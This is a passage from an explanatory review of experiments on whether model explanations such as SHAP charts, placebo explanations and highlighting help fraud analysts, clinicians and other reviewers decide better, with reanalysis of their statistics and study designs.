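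Only 15% of the payments in the band were fraudulent, so the analysts were right to approve most of them. Of the payments they refused, 31% were fraudulent with the data alone and 42% with the score. Both figures are above the break-even point of 21%, so the refusals were worthwhile on average, although most of the people refused were honest.

The scores from this merchant's classifier are easy to misread. They run from 0 to 1,000, and analysts review payments that score from 500 to 617. An analyst who read 560 as a 56% chance of fraud would refuse every payment in that range.

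Both versions of the paper give α as −3, which is a sign error. The formula for PDR adds up losses, so a negative α would count each missed fraud as a benefit. A negative value makes sense in a calculation of revenue, where a missed fraud is a loss. The published results appear to have been calculated with α = 3. The published PDR for the arm with the score is 8.9%. If all payments had the same value, the error rates in that arm would give a PDR of 9.1% with α = 3 and −4.3% with α = −3.

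| Screen | PDR |
|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 8.9% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% |
| With LIME | 11.6% |
| With random features | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% |

If all payments had equal value, approving everything would give a PDR of 13.2%. The analysts did better than that in every arm, which wasn't visible from their accuracy. Measured by PDR, the score's 6-point gain in accuracy was worth little, because the analysts avoided $80 mistakes but kept making $300 ones.

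None of the differences in PDR between arms was significant. The researchers repeated the comparison with many other cost values, including a missed fraud costing from one to six times the payment, and again found no significant difference. The result therefore doesn't seem to depend on the chosen costs, but it could still be due to the small sample. Even if every payment had the same value, the margin of error on the difference between two arms would be more than two points, and a few large payments could widen it considerably. LIME's PDR was 2.7 points above that of the score alone, a loss that would matter to a merchant if it were real.

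PDR also has to be read together with decision time, because it counts every escalated payment as correctly decided and excludes the senior analyst's wages. An analyst who escalated every payment would have a perfect PDR of zero but an average decision time of more than ten minutes.

### Explanations with nothing in them

An explanation might affect decisions merely by being on the screen, regardless of its content. It could make an analyst pause and look again. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (2023), people who believed an AI was helping them performed better and responded faster, although the AI was fake and the researchers had told them to expect it to perform poorly.

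Amarasinghe and colleagues tested for this with two placebo explanations. One listed features picked at random from the model's full set. The other listed facts unrelated to fraud, such as the number of cents in the price, the customer's house number or the last two digits of the internet address. The researchers randomly marked each irrelevant fact as raising or lowering the suspicion of fraud.

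The analysts noticed the difference when the explanations were placebos. They rated the information on those screens much worse than on the screen with the data alone, although those screens showed the same data plus the score. They were also less confident than with real explanations, and about as confident as with the score and no explanation. The placebo arms came last in the experiment, so practice alone can't explain the higher confidence with real explanations.

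But their decisions were about as good as with real explanations. Accuracy was 81% and 83%, and PDR was 9.7% and 9.0%. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that the content of the real explanations helped anyone decide.

The analysts seem to have spent time on the explanations to the end, even when the explanations were useless. Excluding the ten-minute penalty for escalating a payment, they took about 38 seconds with the score alone, 48 with SHAP, 49 with random features and 53 with irrelevant ones. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the analysts had stopped reading the explanations by the time they saw random features, near the end, because they took 11 seconds less with those than with SHAP, the first explanation they saw. But the penalty accounts for that whole difference, since the analysts escalated fewer payments with random features.

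Recall is the only measure on which a placebo looks harmful. The analysts caught 30% of frauds when shown irrelevant features, compared with 49% when shown only the score. A simple test on the approximate counts gives a p-value of about 0.02. But this is the largest of five such gaps, and correcting for having singled it out would raise the p-value to near the researchers' threshold of 0.10.

### How many frauds could the analysts have missed?

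Recall was also lower with the real explanations, at 38% to 41%, than with the score, at 49%. The researchers found no significant difference, but they had little chance of finding one, because recall depends only on the frauds and each arm had just 75 of them (15% of 500 payments).

For an 80% chance of detecting a change at the usual threshold of 0.05, the difference between two recall rates *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> has to be about

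$$(1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{r_1(1-r_1) + r_2(1-r_2)}{75}}.$$

If the analysts catch 49% of frauds with the score, recall with an explanation would have to fall to about 27%, a drop of 22 percentage points, for the study to detect the difference reliably. At the researchers' looser significance threshold of 0.10, the drop would still have to be about 20 points. Recall fell by 11 points with SHAP, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 27 points to a gain of 5.

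If analysts reviewed 1,000 payments of $100 each, 150 of them fraudulent, a drop in recall from 49% to 39% would let 15 more frauds through and cost the merchant $4,500. If the false positive rate also fell from 12% to 10%, the analysts would refuse 17 fewer honest customers, which would save $1,360. The explanations would therefore cost the merchant about $3,100, not counting the extra time.

The pattern across arms makes the drop look less like chance. Recall was 49% in both arms without bars and 30% to 41% in the five arms with bars, real or placebo. When the arms are pooled, the analysts caught 49% of about 150 frauds without bars and 37% of about 375 with them, with a p-value of about 0.01. The evidence is weaker than that p-value suggests, because the comparison was made after the fact and treats decisions by three people as independent.

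Even if the drop is real, the bars may not have caused it. All three analysts went through the arms in the same order, first the data, then the score, then the explanations. They refused 22% of payments in the first arm, 17% in the second and 12% to 16% in the rest. They may have grown more lenient as they got used to seeing few frauds, got bored or wanted to finish. The bars could also have made them more lenient, for instance by showing reasons for approval in green. Because the order was fixed, the experiment can't separate these possibilities.

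The same problem affects the benefits of the score. Analysts who have already reviewed 500 payments may work faster and escalate less whether or not a score appears. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found a strong effect of practice in their own experiment, where the typical decision time was 21% lower for each additional unit on their logarithmic scale of cases already reviewed. Practice alone could explain the 13% fall in the analysts' own time between the data-only arm and the arm with the score.

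Amarasinghe and colleagues randomly assigned payments to the arms, so the difficulty of the payments should be similar in each. They also checked that their results held when they allowed for differences between the analysts, which guards against one analyst's habits distorting the comparison. Three analysts are a tiny sample of the profession, although they were all the organisation had for this work.

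### What the analysts wanted instead

Afterwards, the researchers interviewed all three analysts about how they had used the explanations. One used the bars to find parts of the data that deserved a closer look, and paid more attention to the bars if they kept making sense given past experience. Another stopped using explanations that did not make sense, which made reviewing payments much faster. The third read the explanations carefully and checked them against the data, but expected to get faster as trust in them grew.

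Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that at least some of the analysts checked the feature values in the explanations more thoroughly during the experiment than they would have at work. One analyst found the experiment much less stressful than the job because there were far fewer payments to review in the time available. Under normal pressure, analysts might ignore the explanations and lose no time, or trust them without checking.

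The analysts said they were trying to be both fast and correct, which supports the choice of measures. At work, though, managers often tell them what to prioritize, and this can change with the season or the client. Speed may matter more than usual around Black Friday, for instance. A single set of costs, such as the one behind PDR, can't reflect these changes.

The analysts also lacked the feedback they get at work on how well they are doing and which cases they got wrong. With that feedback they might learn which bars to trust, so a short experiment could understate how much explanations help after months of use.

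When asked what would help more, the analysts said they wanted an easy way to check an explanation against the rest of the data and against how they or their team usually decide. They also wanted to know how accurate the explanations had been on earlier payments. One asked for all the important information in a single window because scrolling took time. Most of these requests concern information that a SHAP chart doesn't contain.

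*A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences* (2026) starts from a similar observation, that analysts often compare a payment with earlier ones to understand why their scores differ. Its software retrieves similar past transactions, and a language model explains the differences in score. The evaluation covers how reliable the software's evidence is but does not establish whether analysts decide better with it. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), which uses a language model to investigate cases, acknowledges that a study with fraud analysts is still needed to show whether the model's output improves reviews or saves time.

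### Eight versions of SHAP

The analysts may have had the wrong kind of SHAP chart. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested their eight ways of treating an unknown feature with 37 participants, who reviewed 3,735 cases. Five of the participants were professional fraud analysts, but 28 of the 37 rated their knowledge of machine learning as moderate or high, and 25 already knew about Shapley values.

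The cases came from card payments, two credit datasets, a census income dataset and a maternal health dataset. Each participant saw different versions in random order, along with some cases with no explanation. This design avoids the main weakness of the two earlier experiments. After each case, participants rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong and the explanation as clear or confusing.

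The table gives odds ratios. An accuracy ratio above 1 means that analysts had higher odds of making a correct decision with an explanation than without one. A confidence ratio above 1 means that they had higher odds of giving a higher confidence rating. The clarity ratios use the average explanation as the baseline instead.

| How SHAP fills in an unknown feature | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
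|---|---|---|---|
| With zero | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| With the average value | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| With any value in its range, all equally likely | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| With values from past cases, keeping unknown features together | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| With values from past cases, one feature at a time | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| With values from past cases that share the known features | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
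| With values from an altered case that gets a different prediction | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| With values from past cases whose scores fall in a chosen range | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

No version reliably improved accuracy, and the eight ratios average slightly below 1, but each ratio is still quite uncertain. If a participant would be right 70% of the time without an explanation, their accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 80% with the best version (1.19) and from 55% to 72% with the worst (0.76). The experiment makes it unlikely that SHAP explanations in general help a lot, but it can't rule out a useful gain from one particular version.

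Three versions of the explanation raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about half, and a fourth had a borderline effect, with an odds ratio of 1.30. If participants were strongly confident in 40% of decisions without an explanation, an odds ratio of 1.5 would raise that to 50%. The version participants found clearest was not one of the three, so better understanding of the chart does not alone explain the increase in confidence.

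The explanations saved no time either. The typical decision took between 0% and 16% longer with them, depending on the version.

The professionals were about as accurate as everyone else (odds ratio 0.94, with an interval from 0.66 to 1.34). Most of the datasets had nothing to do with payment fraud, which makes this result less surprising. It also means the study provides little evidence about how analysts perform on cases they know well.

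Oliveira e Silva and colleagues describe higher confidence with unchanged accuracy as a severe risk of automation bias. Higher confidence alone doesn't establish that bias, because someone can feel surer of a decision they would have made anyway. To show it, the researchers would need to find that explanations made people follow wrong predictions more often, but their published comparisons don't include how often people followed the model.

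### When the score is wrong

The largest effect in the study came from error in the model's score, not from SHAP. The further the score was from the true outcome, the worse people did. Each unit of error multiplied their odds of being right by 0.19, which would lower a participant's accuracy from 80% to 43%.

People may well have followed the score when it was wrong, but the same result would appear if they had ignored it completely. Suppose an honest customer, travelling abroad with a new phone, orders gift cards for a friend at two in the morning. The classifier would probably give this order a high score, and a person who saw the order data without the score would probably suspect fraud too. Zhang and colleagues found that their crowd workers, when judging incomes on their own, also struggled with the cases that were hard for the model.

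The researchers allowed for how uncertain the model was, which accounts for uncertain scores such as 0.50 but not for confident errors, such as a score of 0.95 for an honest customer. Those errors are the most likely to mislead both people and software.

Separating reliance from difficulty would require a comparison with people who couldn't see the score, and the study seems to have had no such group. Its control condition is called "no-explanation", and the researchers write that they kept the model's outputs the same throughout. So the control screen almost certainly showed the score, although they don't say this explicitly.

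Suppose a second group had reviewed the same cases without seeing the score, and the model was badly wrong about 100 of them. If the people who saw the score were right about 43 of those 100 and the people who didn't were right about 45, the cases were hard. If the people who didn't see it were right about 65, seeing the score led the others into about 22 additional mistakes.

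## Why can explanations raise confidence without improving decisions?

Fraud analysts became more confident when they saw an explanation of the score, but their decisions did not improve. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports the same pattern among people who solved visual puzzles alone, then with the AI's prediction, then with its explanation as well. The prediction raised their accuracy (p < 0.001). Adding the explanation left accuracy at about 49% (p = 0.96) and raised confidence (p = 0.01), though part of that rise may have come from looking at the puzzle a third time.

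Higher confidence is fine in a reviewer who had too little, but it does harm when it also rises on wrong decisions, because a reviewer who feels sure has less reason to open another record or ask a colleague. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), a study of written accounts of a model's explanations, average confidence in wrong answers rose from 3.46 on the most basic screen to 3.90 on the fullest. The published averages imply that confidence in right answers rose from about 3.1 to 3.95. Accuracy did not change significantly. On the fullest screen, participants were almost as sure of their wrong answers as of their right ones, so their confidence gave almost no indication of which answers needed a second look.

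At least five mechanisms could produce this pattern. They can operate together, but each needs a different test.

### Sensible reasons for false alerts

False alerts can also come with sensible explanations, so a reviewer who agrees with the chart has learned little about whether the alert is correct. Suppose reviewers at the gift-card shop find the longest bar sensible on 95% of true alerts and 90% of false ones. The likelihood ratio is 1.06, so for an alert with a calibrated score of 0.70, a sensible bar raises the chance of fraud from 70% to 71%. An odd-looking bar would be better evidence, because it would appear on 5% of true alerts and 10% of false ones and would lower the chance to 54%, but only six or seven alerts in a hundred would have one.

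People also have to notice when an explanation is odd. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), participants guessed people's ages from photographs with a model's help. Some saw highlighting that was clearly off the face, yet most still called the explanations reasonable. On a seven-point scale, they rated good explanations 5.37, misleading ones 5.05 and random ones 4.71. The faulty explanations did not significantly reduce how closely people's guesses followed the model, although the confidence interval for random ones included shifts of up to about a year and a half.

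Researchers could test this mechanism on alerts by asking reviewers to rate how sensible each explanation is, then comparing the ratings for true and false alerts with the same score. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and Bakdash, 2020) measured how well participants could tell when the AI was right, but did not collect such ratings. Participants could tell to some extent, and adding an explanation made no significant difference.

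### Agreement with the reviewer's own beliefs

Two reviewers can read the same chart differently. A reviewer who has always distrusted night-time orders will welcome a long bar for the hour of the order, while a colleague who works nights may give it little weight. If people become more confident whenever a chart repeats what they already believe, their confidence will depend on their beliefs as well as on the case.

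Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, looked for this effect at a European public employment agency. Counsellors at six job centres saw an algorithm's rating of each newly registered person's risk of staying unemployed for a year or more (low, medium or high) and could keep or change it. At three randomly chosen centres, they also saw the six features that SHAP ranked highest. Counsellors then rated their confidence in the final assessment from 1 to 5.

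The researchers never asked the counsellors what they believed. They used a statistical model to find the seven features that best predicted the counsellors' final ratings, including age, a welfare subsidy and earlier long-term unemployment. Then they counted how many of the seven were among SHAP's top six for each person. Their regression gives these average confidence ratings:

| | None of the seven in SHAP's top six | Four or more in SHAP's top six |
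|---|---|---|
| Counsellors without the chart | 3.88 | 3.73 |
| Counsellors with the chart | 3.63 | 3.77 |

Wan and colleagues report a difference of 0.28 between the two columns' changes and attribute it to confirmation bias. Most of the difference comes from the left-hand column. A chart that had nothing in common with the counsellors' beliefs was associated with a fall of 0.25, whereas one that matched them was associated with a rise of only about 0.03. The effect was more like typical confirmation bias when counsellors overrode the algorithm to give a higher risk. If the chart then showed at least two of the features that typically led them to raise the risk, their confidence was 0.18 higher than without a chart. There was no such rise when they lowered the risk.

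The published significance levels, most of which are below 0.01, also make the evidence look stronger than it is. The researchers calculated them by shuffling individual assessments, but they had assigned the charts to whole job centres. There are only 20 ways to choose three centres out of six, so a test that shuffled centres could not produce a p-value below 0.05. The inferred beliefs are uncertain too, because the counsellors had seen the algorithm's rating before they gave their own.

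The bigger gap is that the experiment measured confidence but not accuracy. If the algorithm was less reliable when it relied on unexpected features, the counsellors were right to be less confident in those cases. A better test would record each reviewer's beliefs in advance, then compare charts that match those beliefs with charts that don't, using alerts with known outcomes. Confirming reviewers' beliefs would be harmful if matching charts raised confidence as much on false alerts as on true ones.

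Research on advice without feature charts is consistent with this. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), people diagnosed their own symptoms and then heard an AI's view. Their confidence rose substantially when the AI agreed with them and barely fell when it contradicted them. They also dealt with agreeing advice faster. However, many people changed their answer after a contradiction, and someone who has just adopted the AI's diagnosis has no strong reason to doubt it.

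### Misread bars

A SHAP chart explains less than most reviewers want to know. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) points out that people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another. The chart compares the score only with the base value, which is 0.20 in the gift-card shop, and there may be no actual order with that score. A reviewer would more naturally want to know how this order differs from the honest night-time orders that look like it, which the bars don't show.

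The length of a bar also depends on how the developers recorded the data. Take the order in which the unfamiliar e-mail address had a bar of 0.35 and the new device one of 0.15. Suppose the developers record the device twice, once as "new device" and once as "no earlier orders from this device", and the classifier's scores stay the same. Suppose too that SHAP fills in unknown features from past orders that share the known ones, so that either device feature reveals the other. Whichever device feature enters second then adds nothing. Averaging over the six possible orders gives

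$$\phi_{\text{email}} = \tfrac{1}{3}(0.30) + \tfrac{2}{3}(0.40) = 0.367, \qquad \phi_{\text{device}} = \tfrac{1}{3}(0.10) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.20) = 0.067$$

for the address and for each of the two device features. The bars still add up to 0.50, but the longest device bar has shrunk by more than half. A reviewer would conclude that the device matters less, although nothing about the order or its score has changed.

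A bar also doesn't show what would happen if the feature had a different value. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a score that peaks at a certain input and falls on either side. At the peak the bar is large and positive, so a reviewer might expect a higher input to raise the score further, but it would lower it. If thieves kept their orders near €400 to avoid attention, a long bar for the amount on a €400 order would not mean that an €800 order was more suspicious.

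According to Kumar and colleagues, people fill these gaps with stories and whatever confirms their view. They cite fieldwork by Passi and Jackson at a company where managers declared a model useful because its most important features matched their business intuition. When other features looked wrong, a data scientist explained that models use "a lot of complex math" to find things people may not know. If strange features are excused this way, looking at a model's features can only raise confidence in it. Kumar and colleagues also cite a study by Kaur and others in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP output but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for use.

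These observations concern people who build or commission models, so they are indirect evidence about alert reviewers. A study could ask reviewers questions with known answers, such as whether a larger order would have scored higher, and then teach half of them to read the chart correctly. If misreading produces the extra confidence, the training should reduce it.

### Explanations that only some people can use

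An explanation can describe the classifier correctly and still be of no use to many of the people who read it. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict how an AI would classify wavy lines, a task known as forward simulation. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley. Random peaks and valleys elsewhere looked much the same, so participants needed the explanation's highlighting to find the right stretch.

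The researchers had generated the lines themselves, so they knew exactly where the highlighting belonged. They showed each participant highlighting that covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the right stretch, with the rest on the part next to it. Participants practiced on 20 lines with feedback, then judged 20 more without it, and guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

| Correctness of the highlighting | Average accuracy | Described the rule correctly |
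|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 63% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 53% | 2 of 48 |

The average of 69% combines very different scores. With perfect highlighting, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 lines right, while many of the others stayed near chance. Even among those 23, only 12 could state the AI's rule. Across all four groups, a total of 23 people described only the highlighting when asked for the rule.

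People's sense of understanding fell much less than their accuracy. With perfect highlighting, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. When the highlighting was 70% and 55% correct, average accuracy was close to guessing, but 40% and 37% still agreed. Ratings of the explanations correlated with accuracy only in the group with perfect highlighting, and the correlation there was weak to moderate. An explanation can therefore give people a sense of understanding that they would lose if they had to apply it.

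The experiment had no group without highlighting, so it can't show whether the poorer explanations were useless or misleading. Participants also didn't have to decide whether the AI was right. But the results suggest why a small benefit might disappear in an average. If a SHAP chart made 45% of reviewers six percentage points more accurate and didn't help the rest, the average gain would be 2.7 points. To test for this in alert review, researchers could first check who can predict the classifier's output from the chart, then compare the chart's effect on those people's decisions with its effect on everyone else's.

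### Attention and extra reading

Charts can lead reviewers to facts they would otherwise have missed, as the written reasons in the grades experiment suggest, but they also take time to read. The benefit depends on what the reviewer does next. For example, a bar for a new delivery address is useful if it prompts the reviewer to look for a record of a house move, but it only adds reading time if they just confirm that the address is new and return to the score.

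Reading more may make people feel surer. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, confidence averaged 3.33 with the basic screen, 3.41 and 3.50 with one of two kinds of supporting information, and 3.81 with both. Accuracy stayed between 36% and 42%, with no significant differences. A written account of the same information did not significantly raise either measure. These participants may have felt more thorough without having found anything decisive.

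Extra detail can also make a model's mistakes harder to notice. Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which people who could see the workings of a simple model were worse at noticing its large errors, apparently because they had too much to take in.

However, explanations did not raise confidence among the shift planners in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, who were given only short reasons such as "reduction of overstaffing". These reasons may have been too short to seem thorough, or experienced planners may already have known them. Ranges showing the forecasts' uncertainty made the planners less confident, and the planners often misinterpreted them.

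Researchers could separate the effect of attention from the other mechanisms by highlighting the chart's top features in the case data, without bars, signs or numbers. If reviewers did as well with the highlighting as with the chart, the benefit would come from where they looked rather than from the SHAP values. Researchers could also check which records reviewers opened after seeing the chart to learn whether it had led them to new evidence.

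### Explanations that make an answer easy to check

Some explanations improve decisions, and *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes that they do so to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. Its main example is a maze. If an AI says only that there is a way through, a person who wants to be sure has to solve the maze. If the AI also draws the route, the person can follow it and see in seconds whether it crosses a wall. Even an AI that is worse at mazes than the person can save them effort this way, because its mistakes are easy to catch.

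Checking a route can confirm that a maze has a way through but can't rule one out, because a route that crosses a wall shows only that the explanation is wrong, and there might be another way through. Whether the check helps also depends on the question. If a maze has three exits and the AI names the nearest, a route to that exit proves only that someone can reach it. Fok and Weld predict that this explanation would not help, but that routes to all three exits would, because people could compare them.

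To support their proposal, they list 29 tasks from earlier experiments and check whether people with the AI's help did better than both people alone and the AI alone. They did in the five tasks where the explanation is judged to have allowed verification. They did not in 21 of the other 24, including those from the studies by Weerts, Zhang and Jesus and their colleagues. In the remaining three, people with the AI's help did better than both, but this was also true when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence score.

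The match may look better than it is because Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification, and it is easier to see an explanation as checkable after it has worked. Their standard of success is also high, since an explanation can help a reviewer without making the reviewer and AI together better than the AI alone. One test would be to have people who don't know the results sort the explanations again. A better test would keep the task the same and vary only how long the answer takes to check.

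### Evidence in a quiz

The strongest recent support comes from *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), which followed 23 experienced quiz players through 24 matches. On bonus questions, each team gave its own answer, then saw the answers of two AI systems, each with a confidence score and a written explanation, and chose a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%. A randomly chosen AI would have been right 59% of the time.

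Teams gave up wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited specific clues in the question. Confidence scores predicted switching only weakly. In one match, one AI repeated the team's own answer with 95% confidence, while the other gave a different answer with 80%. The players preferred the second answer, which was correct, because its explanation cited the text of the question, which they could check at a glance.

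One of the researchers watched the recordings and noted teams' reasons for revising an answer. In the 307 cases where the two AIs had not simply agreed, teams relied on an explanation about 30 times and were right 83% of the time. They relied on a confidence score about 11 times and were right 55% of the time. These numbers are small, but they suggest that explanations can do more than persuade.

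The comparison with confidence scores is weak evidence about well-calibrated scores from a single classifier. Different people had built the 16 AI systems, and a score of 90% from one did not mean the same as 90% from another. When the humans and the AIs disagreed, choosing the answer with the highest score was barely better than chance, so players had good reason to ignore the scores.

Gor and colleagues did not assign the explanations at random. Explanations grounded in the question more often accompanied correct answers, so teams may have switched more with those explanations because the advice was better or the questions were easier. The players also responded to appearances. Quotation marks were the best single predictor of which explanation they chose, but a weak sign that the answer was right.

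Agreement with an AI also misled teams here. Teams failed to adopt the right answer in 20 of 31 cases where their first answer was wrong, one AI repeated it, and the other AI gave the right answer. They failed only 2% of the time in other cases where their first answer was wrong and a correct AI answer was available. Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias. Some of it may be ordinary reasoning, since two votes against one are normally some evidence that an answer is right, and a wrong answer chosen by both a team and an AI is probably plausible.

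### Checking an alert from its bars

A feature attribution doesn't show a reviewer how to check whether an alert is correct. If the chart for a gift-card order has a long bar for an unfamiliar e-mail address, the reviewer can confirm that the address is unfamiliar. But this doesn't establish fraud, because honest customers also send gifts to new addresses. A phone call to the cardholder could settle whether the order is fraudulent, but it would work equally well without the chart.

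Attributions are more useful for finding certain mistakes. Fok and Weld mention a model that diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. In the shop, the longest bar on the chart might be for delivery to a foreign country, and the reviewer might see that the software had treated the American state of Georgia as the country. The chart would save the reviewer time. At five seconds per input, reading all 111 features in the fraud model that Jesus and colleagues studied would take more than nine minutes, while reading the six on the chart would take half a minute.

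Even then, the reviewer has shown only that the explanation gives a bad reason for the alert. The order could still be fraudulent for other reasons, in which case the classifier would be what Fok and Weld call "right for the wrong reason", so rejecting the alert at once would be a mistake. The reviewer would have to correct the country, run the classifier again and judge the order on the new score.

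Such cases are probably rare. Suppose one alert in 20 has an error that the chart exposes, and that reviewers without the chart would decide half of those alerts wrongly. A reviewer who caught all of these errors and then decided correctly would gain 2.5 percentage points in accuracy. That gain might matter on a busy fraud desk, but the experiment by Jesus and colleagues was far too small to detect it.

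## What happens when doctors and security analysts review alerts?

A doctor can examine the patient, and a security analyst can look up what a strange command does to a computer, so both can find evidence that the model never had. If knowing what evidence a score is based on helps anyone, it should help them, because they could add what is missing without counting the same fact twice.

### Intensive-care clinicians thinking aloud

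In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) studied how experts combine a model's advice with their own judgment. They asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while choosing treatments for four patients whose cases came from hospital records. All four had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For three of them, an AI system recommended doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

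These were treatment recommendations, not alerts. An alert is either true or false, but nobody can know whether a sepsis patient would have done better on another treatment, so the researchers measured agreement with the AI instead of accuracy. They also picked moments when the AI's advice differed from what clinicians had most often done, which made disagreement likely.

The recordings fell into four patterns:

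| Pattern | Clinicians | How they used the recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Made their own decision every time |
| Negotiate | 12 | Took some parts and rejected or postponed others |
| Consider | 3 | Followed a recommendation completely or not at all |
| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least part of every recommendation |

One of the negotiators was about to follow the advice to start a vasopressor, but on rechecking the record saw that the patient had received no fluids and decided to give those as well. Another didn't object to the vasopressor but wanted to try fluids first and wait a couple of hours. Alert review has no close equivalent, because a reviewer can't accept part of a recommendation and reject the rest.

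Clinicians who were sure of their first assessment tended to dismiss the AI, sometimes without mentioning it. Those who were unsure deferred to it more easily; one called the choice "a coin toss anyway". Chen and colleagues heard similar accounts from people predicting incomes. Of the 72 decisions for which clinicians saw the AI's advice, it had no visible influence on 45, and clinicians switched to its full recommendation in 12. The count leaves out any influence that a clinician didn't notice or mention.

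Each clinician saw the AI's advice first as plain text, then with a SHAP chart, and then with a chart comparing five possible treatments. On a seven-point scale, they rated the AI 0.83 points higher for usefulness and 1.08 points higher for improving their confidence with the SHAP chart than with the text alone. But their confidence in the treatments they chose did not differ significantly between screens. They chose the same combination of treatments as the AI about 42% of the time on each screen, compared with 33% when they had not seen its advice.

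There were only 24 decisions per screen, so a difference in agreement rates between two screens would have had to be about 28 percentage points to be statistically significant. Everyone also saw the screens in the same order, so growing familiarity with the system could partly explain the higher ratings for the charts.

The SHAP chart also didn't explain the recommendation. The AI sorts patients into 750 groups with similar measurements and recommends the treatment with the best estimated outcome for the patient's group. The chart showed which measurements had put the patient in the group, but not why the treatment suited that group. One clinician couldn't see why a low level of urea in the blood should lead to fluids rather than vasopressors, and went against the AI. Another had expected a different measurement to matter, didn't find it on the chart, and spent extra effort guessing where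 the advice came from.

Eleven clinicians said they would want to examine the patient next. They could raise the patient's legs or use ultrasound to find out whether more fluid would help, and one said this evidence would be more reliable than the algorithm's data. The clinicians had only records in the study, so although the researchers learned what they thought the AI was missing, they couldn't observe whether an explanation helped anyone combine evidence from an examination with the AI's advice.

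### When the model is wrong and the explanation shows why

Diagnosis is closer to alert review because there is usually a right answer. In 2020, Tschandl and colleagues tested different forms of AI support on people diagnosing skin lesions from images. The meta-analysis *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* (2024) lists them as a probability for each possible diagnosis, a single probability that the lesion was malignant, and images of similar lesions. The probabilities for each diagnosis helped more than the similar images did. In the income experiment by Chen and colleagues, similar cases worked better than feature weights, but participants saw no score. Examples may therefore be more useful than feature weights but less useful than a good set of probabilities.

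In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations keep clinicians from being misled by a biased model. Doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from hospitals in 13 American states read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. Some of the predictions came from systematically biased models.

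Jabbour and colleagues found that standard predictions with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their unaided level, while biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points. The 4.4-point gain combines the effects of the predictions and the explanations, so it doesn't show how much the explanations contributed.

The biased models' explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's article *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A clinician who noticed this fault could have ignored the prediction and diagnosed the patient unaided. If every clinician had done so, the loss of 11.3 points would have disappeared, but the explanations did not reduce it.

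The clinicians may have overlooked the irrelevant features, or they may have noticed them and reasoned, correctly, that a diagnosis can be right even when the model based it on irrelevant features. Researchers could find out which by first asking clinicians what the model had relied on and then asking for a diagnosis. If most could name bone density and still followed the prediction, clearer highlighting would not help.

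A study that includes no wrong advice can't show whether explanations help people recognize wrong advice. All the advice in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) was correct, so anything that made participants follow it more often would have raised their accuracy, including a persuasive but uninformative explanation.

### Separating the reasons from the answer

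*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review of research on doctors and medical images, describes an experiment that compared an AI's predictions with and without an explanation. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with the AI's prediction, then with the prediction and a map highlighting the parts of the scan that had influenced it. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the map as well.

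Across 875 readings, the prediction added about 45 correct answers and the map added about 7 more, which was not a significant gain. The order of the screens may partly explain those 7, since the map always came last. The surgeons were still wrong on about one reading in eight before they saw the map, so there were still errors to correct.

The review rated only eight of its 51 studies, including this one, as having a low risk of bias. The study it rated most rigorous compared three kinds of explanation with 118 people who were not medical experts. Another of the eight surveyed 97 clinicians, who gave highlighted images high ratings for clarity and trustworthiness, but as with the fraud analysts, high ratings don't necessarily mean better decisions.

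Highlighting on a scan can show a doctor where to look, but a written argument can also give reasons the doctor can check. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) describes a randomised trial with four groups of physicians. One group of 24 worked without help, another 24 saw a language model's standard output, 30 saw a list of competing diagnoses, and 23 saw the model's reasoning step by step. Comparing the group that saw step-by-step reasoning with the group that saw standard output separates the effect of the reasoning from that of the answer. The groups were so small that a few unusually good readers could noticeably change the results, so a second trial would be valuable whatever the result.

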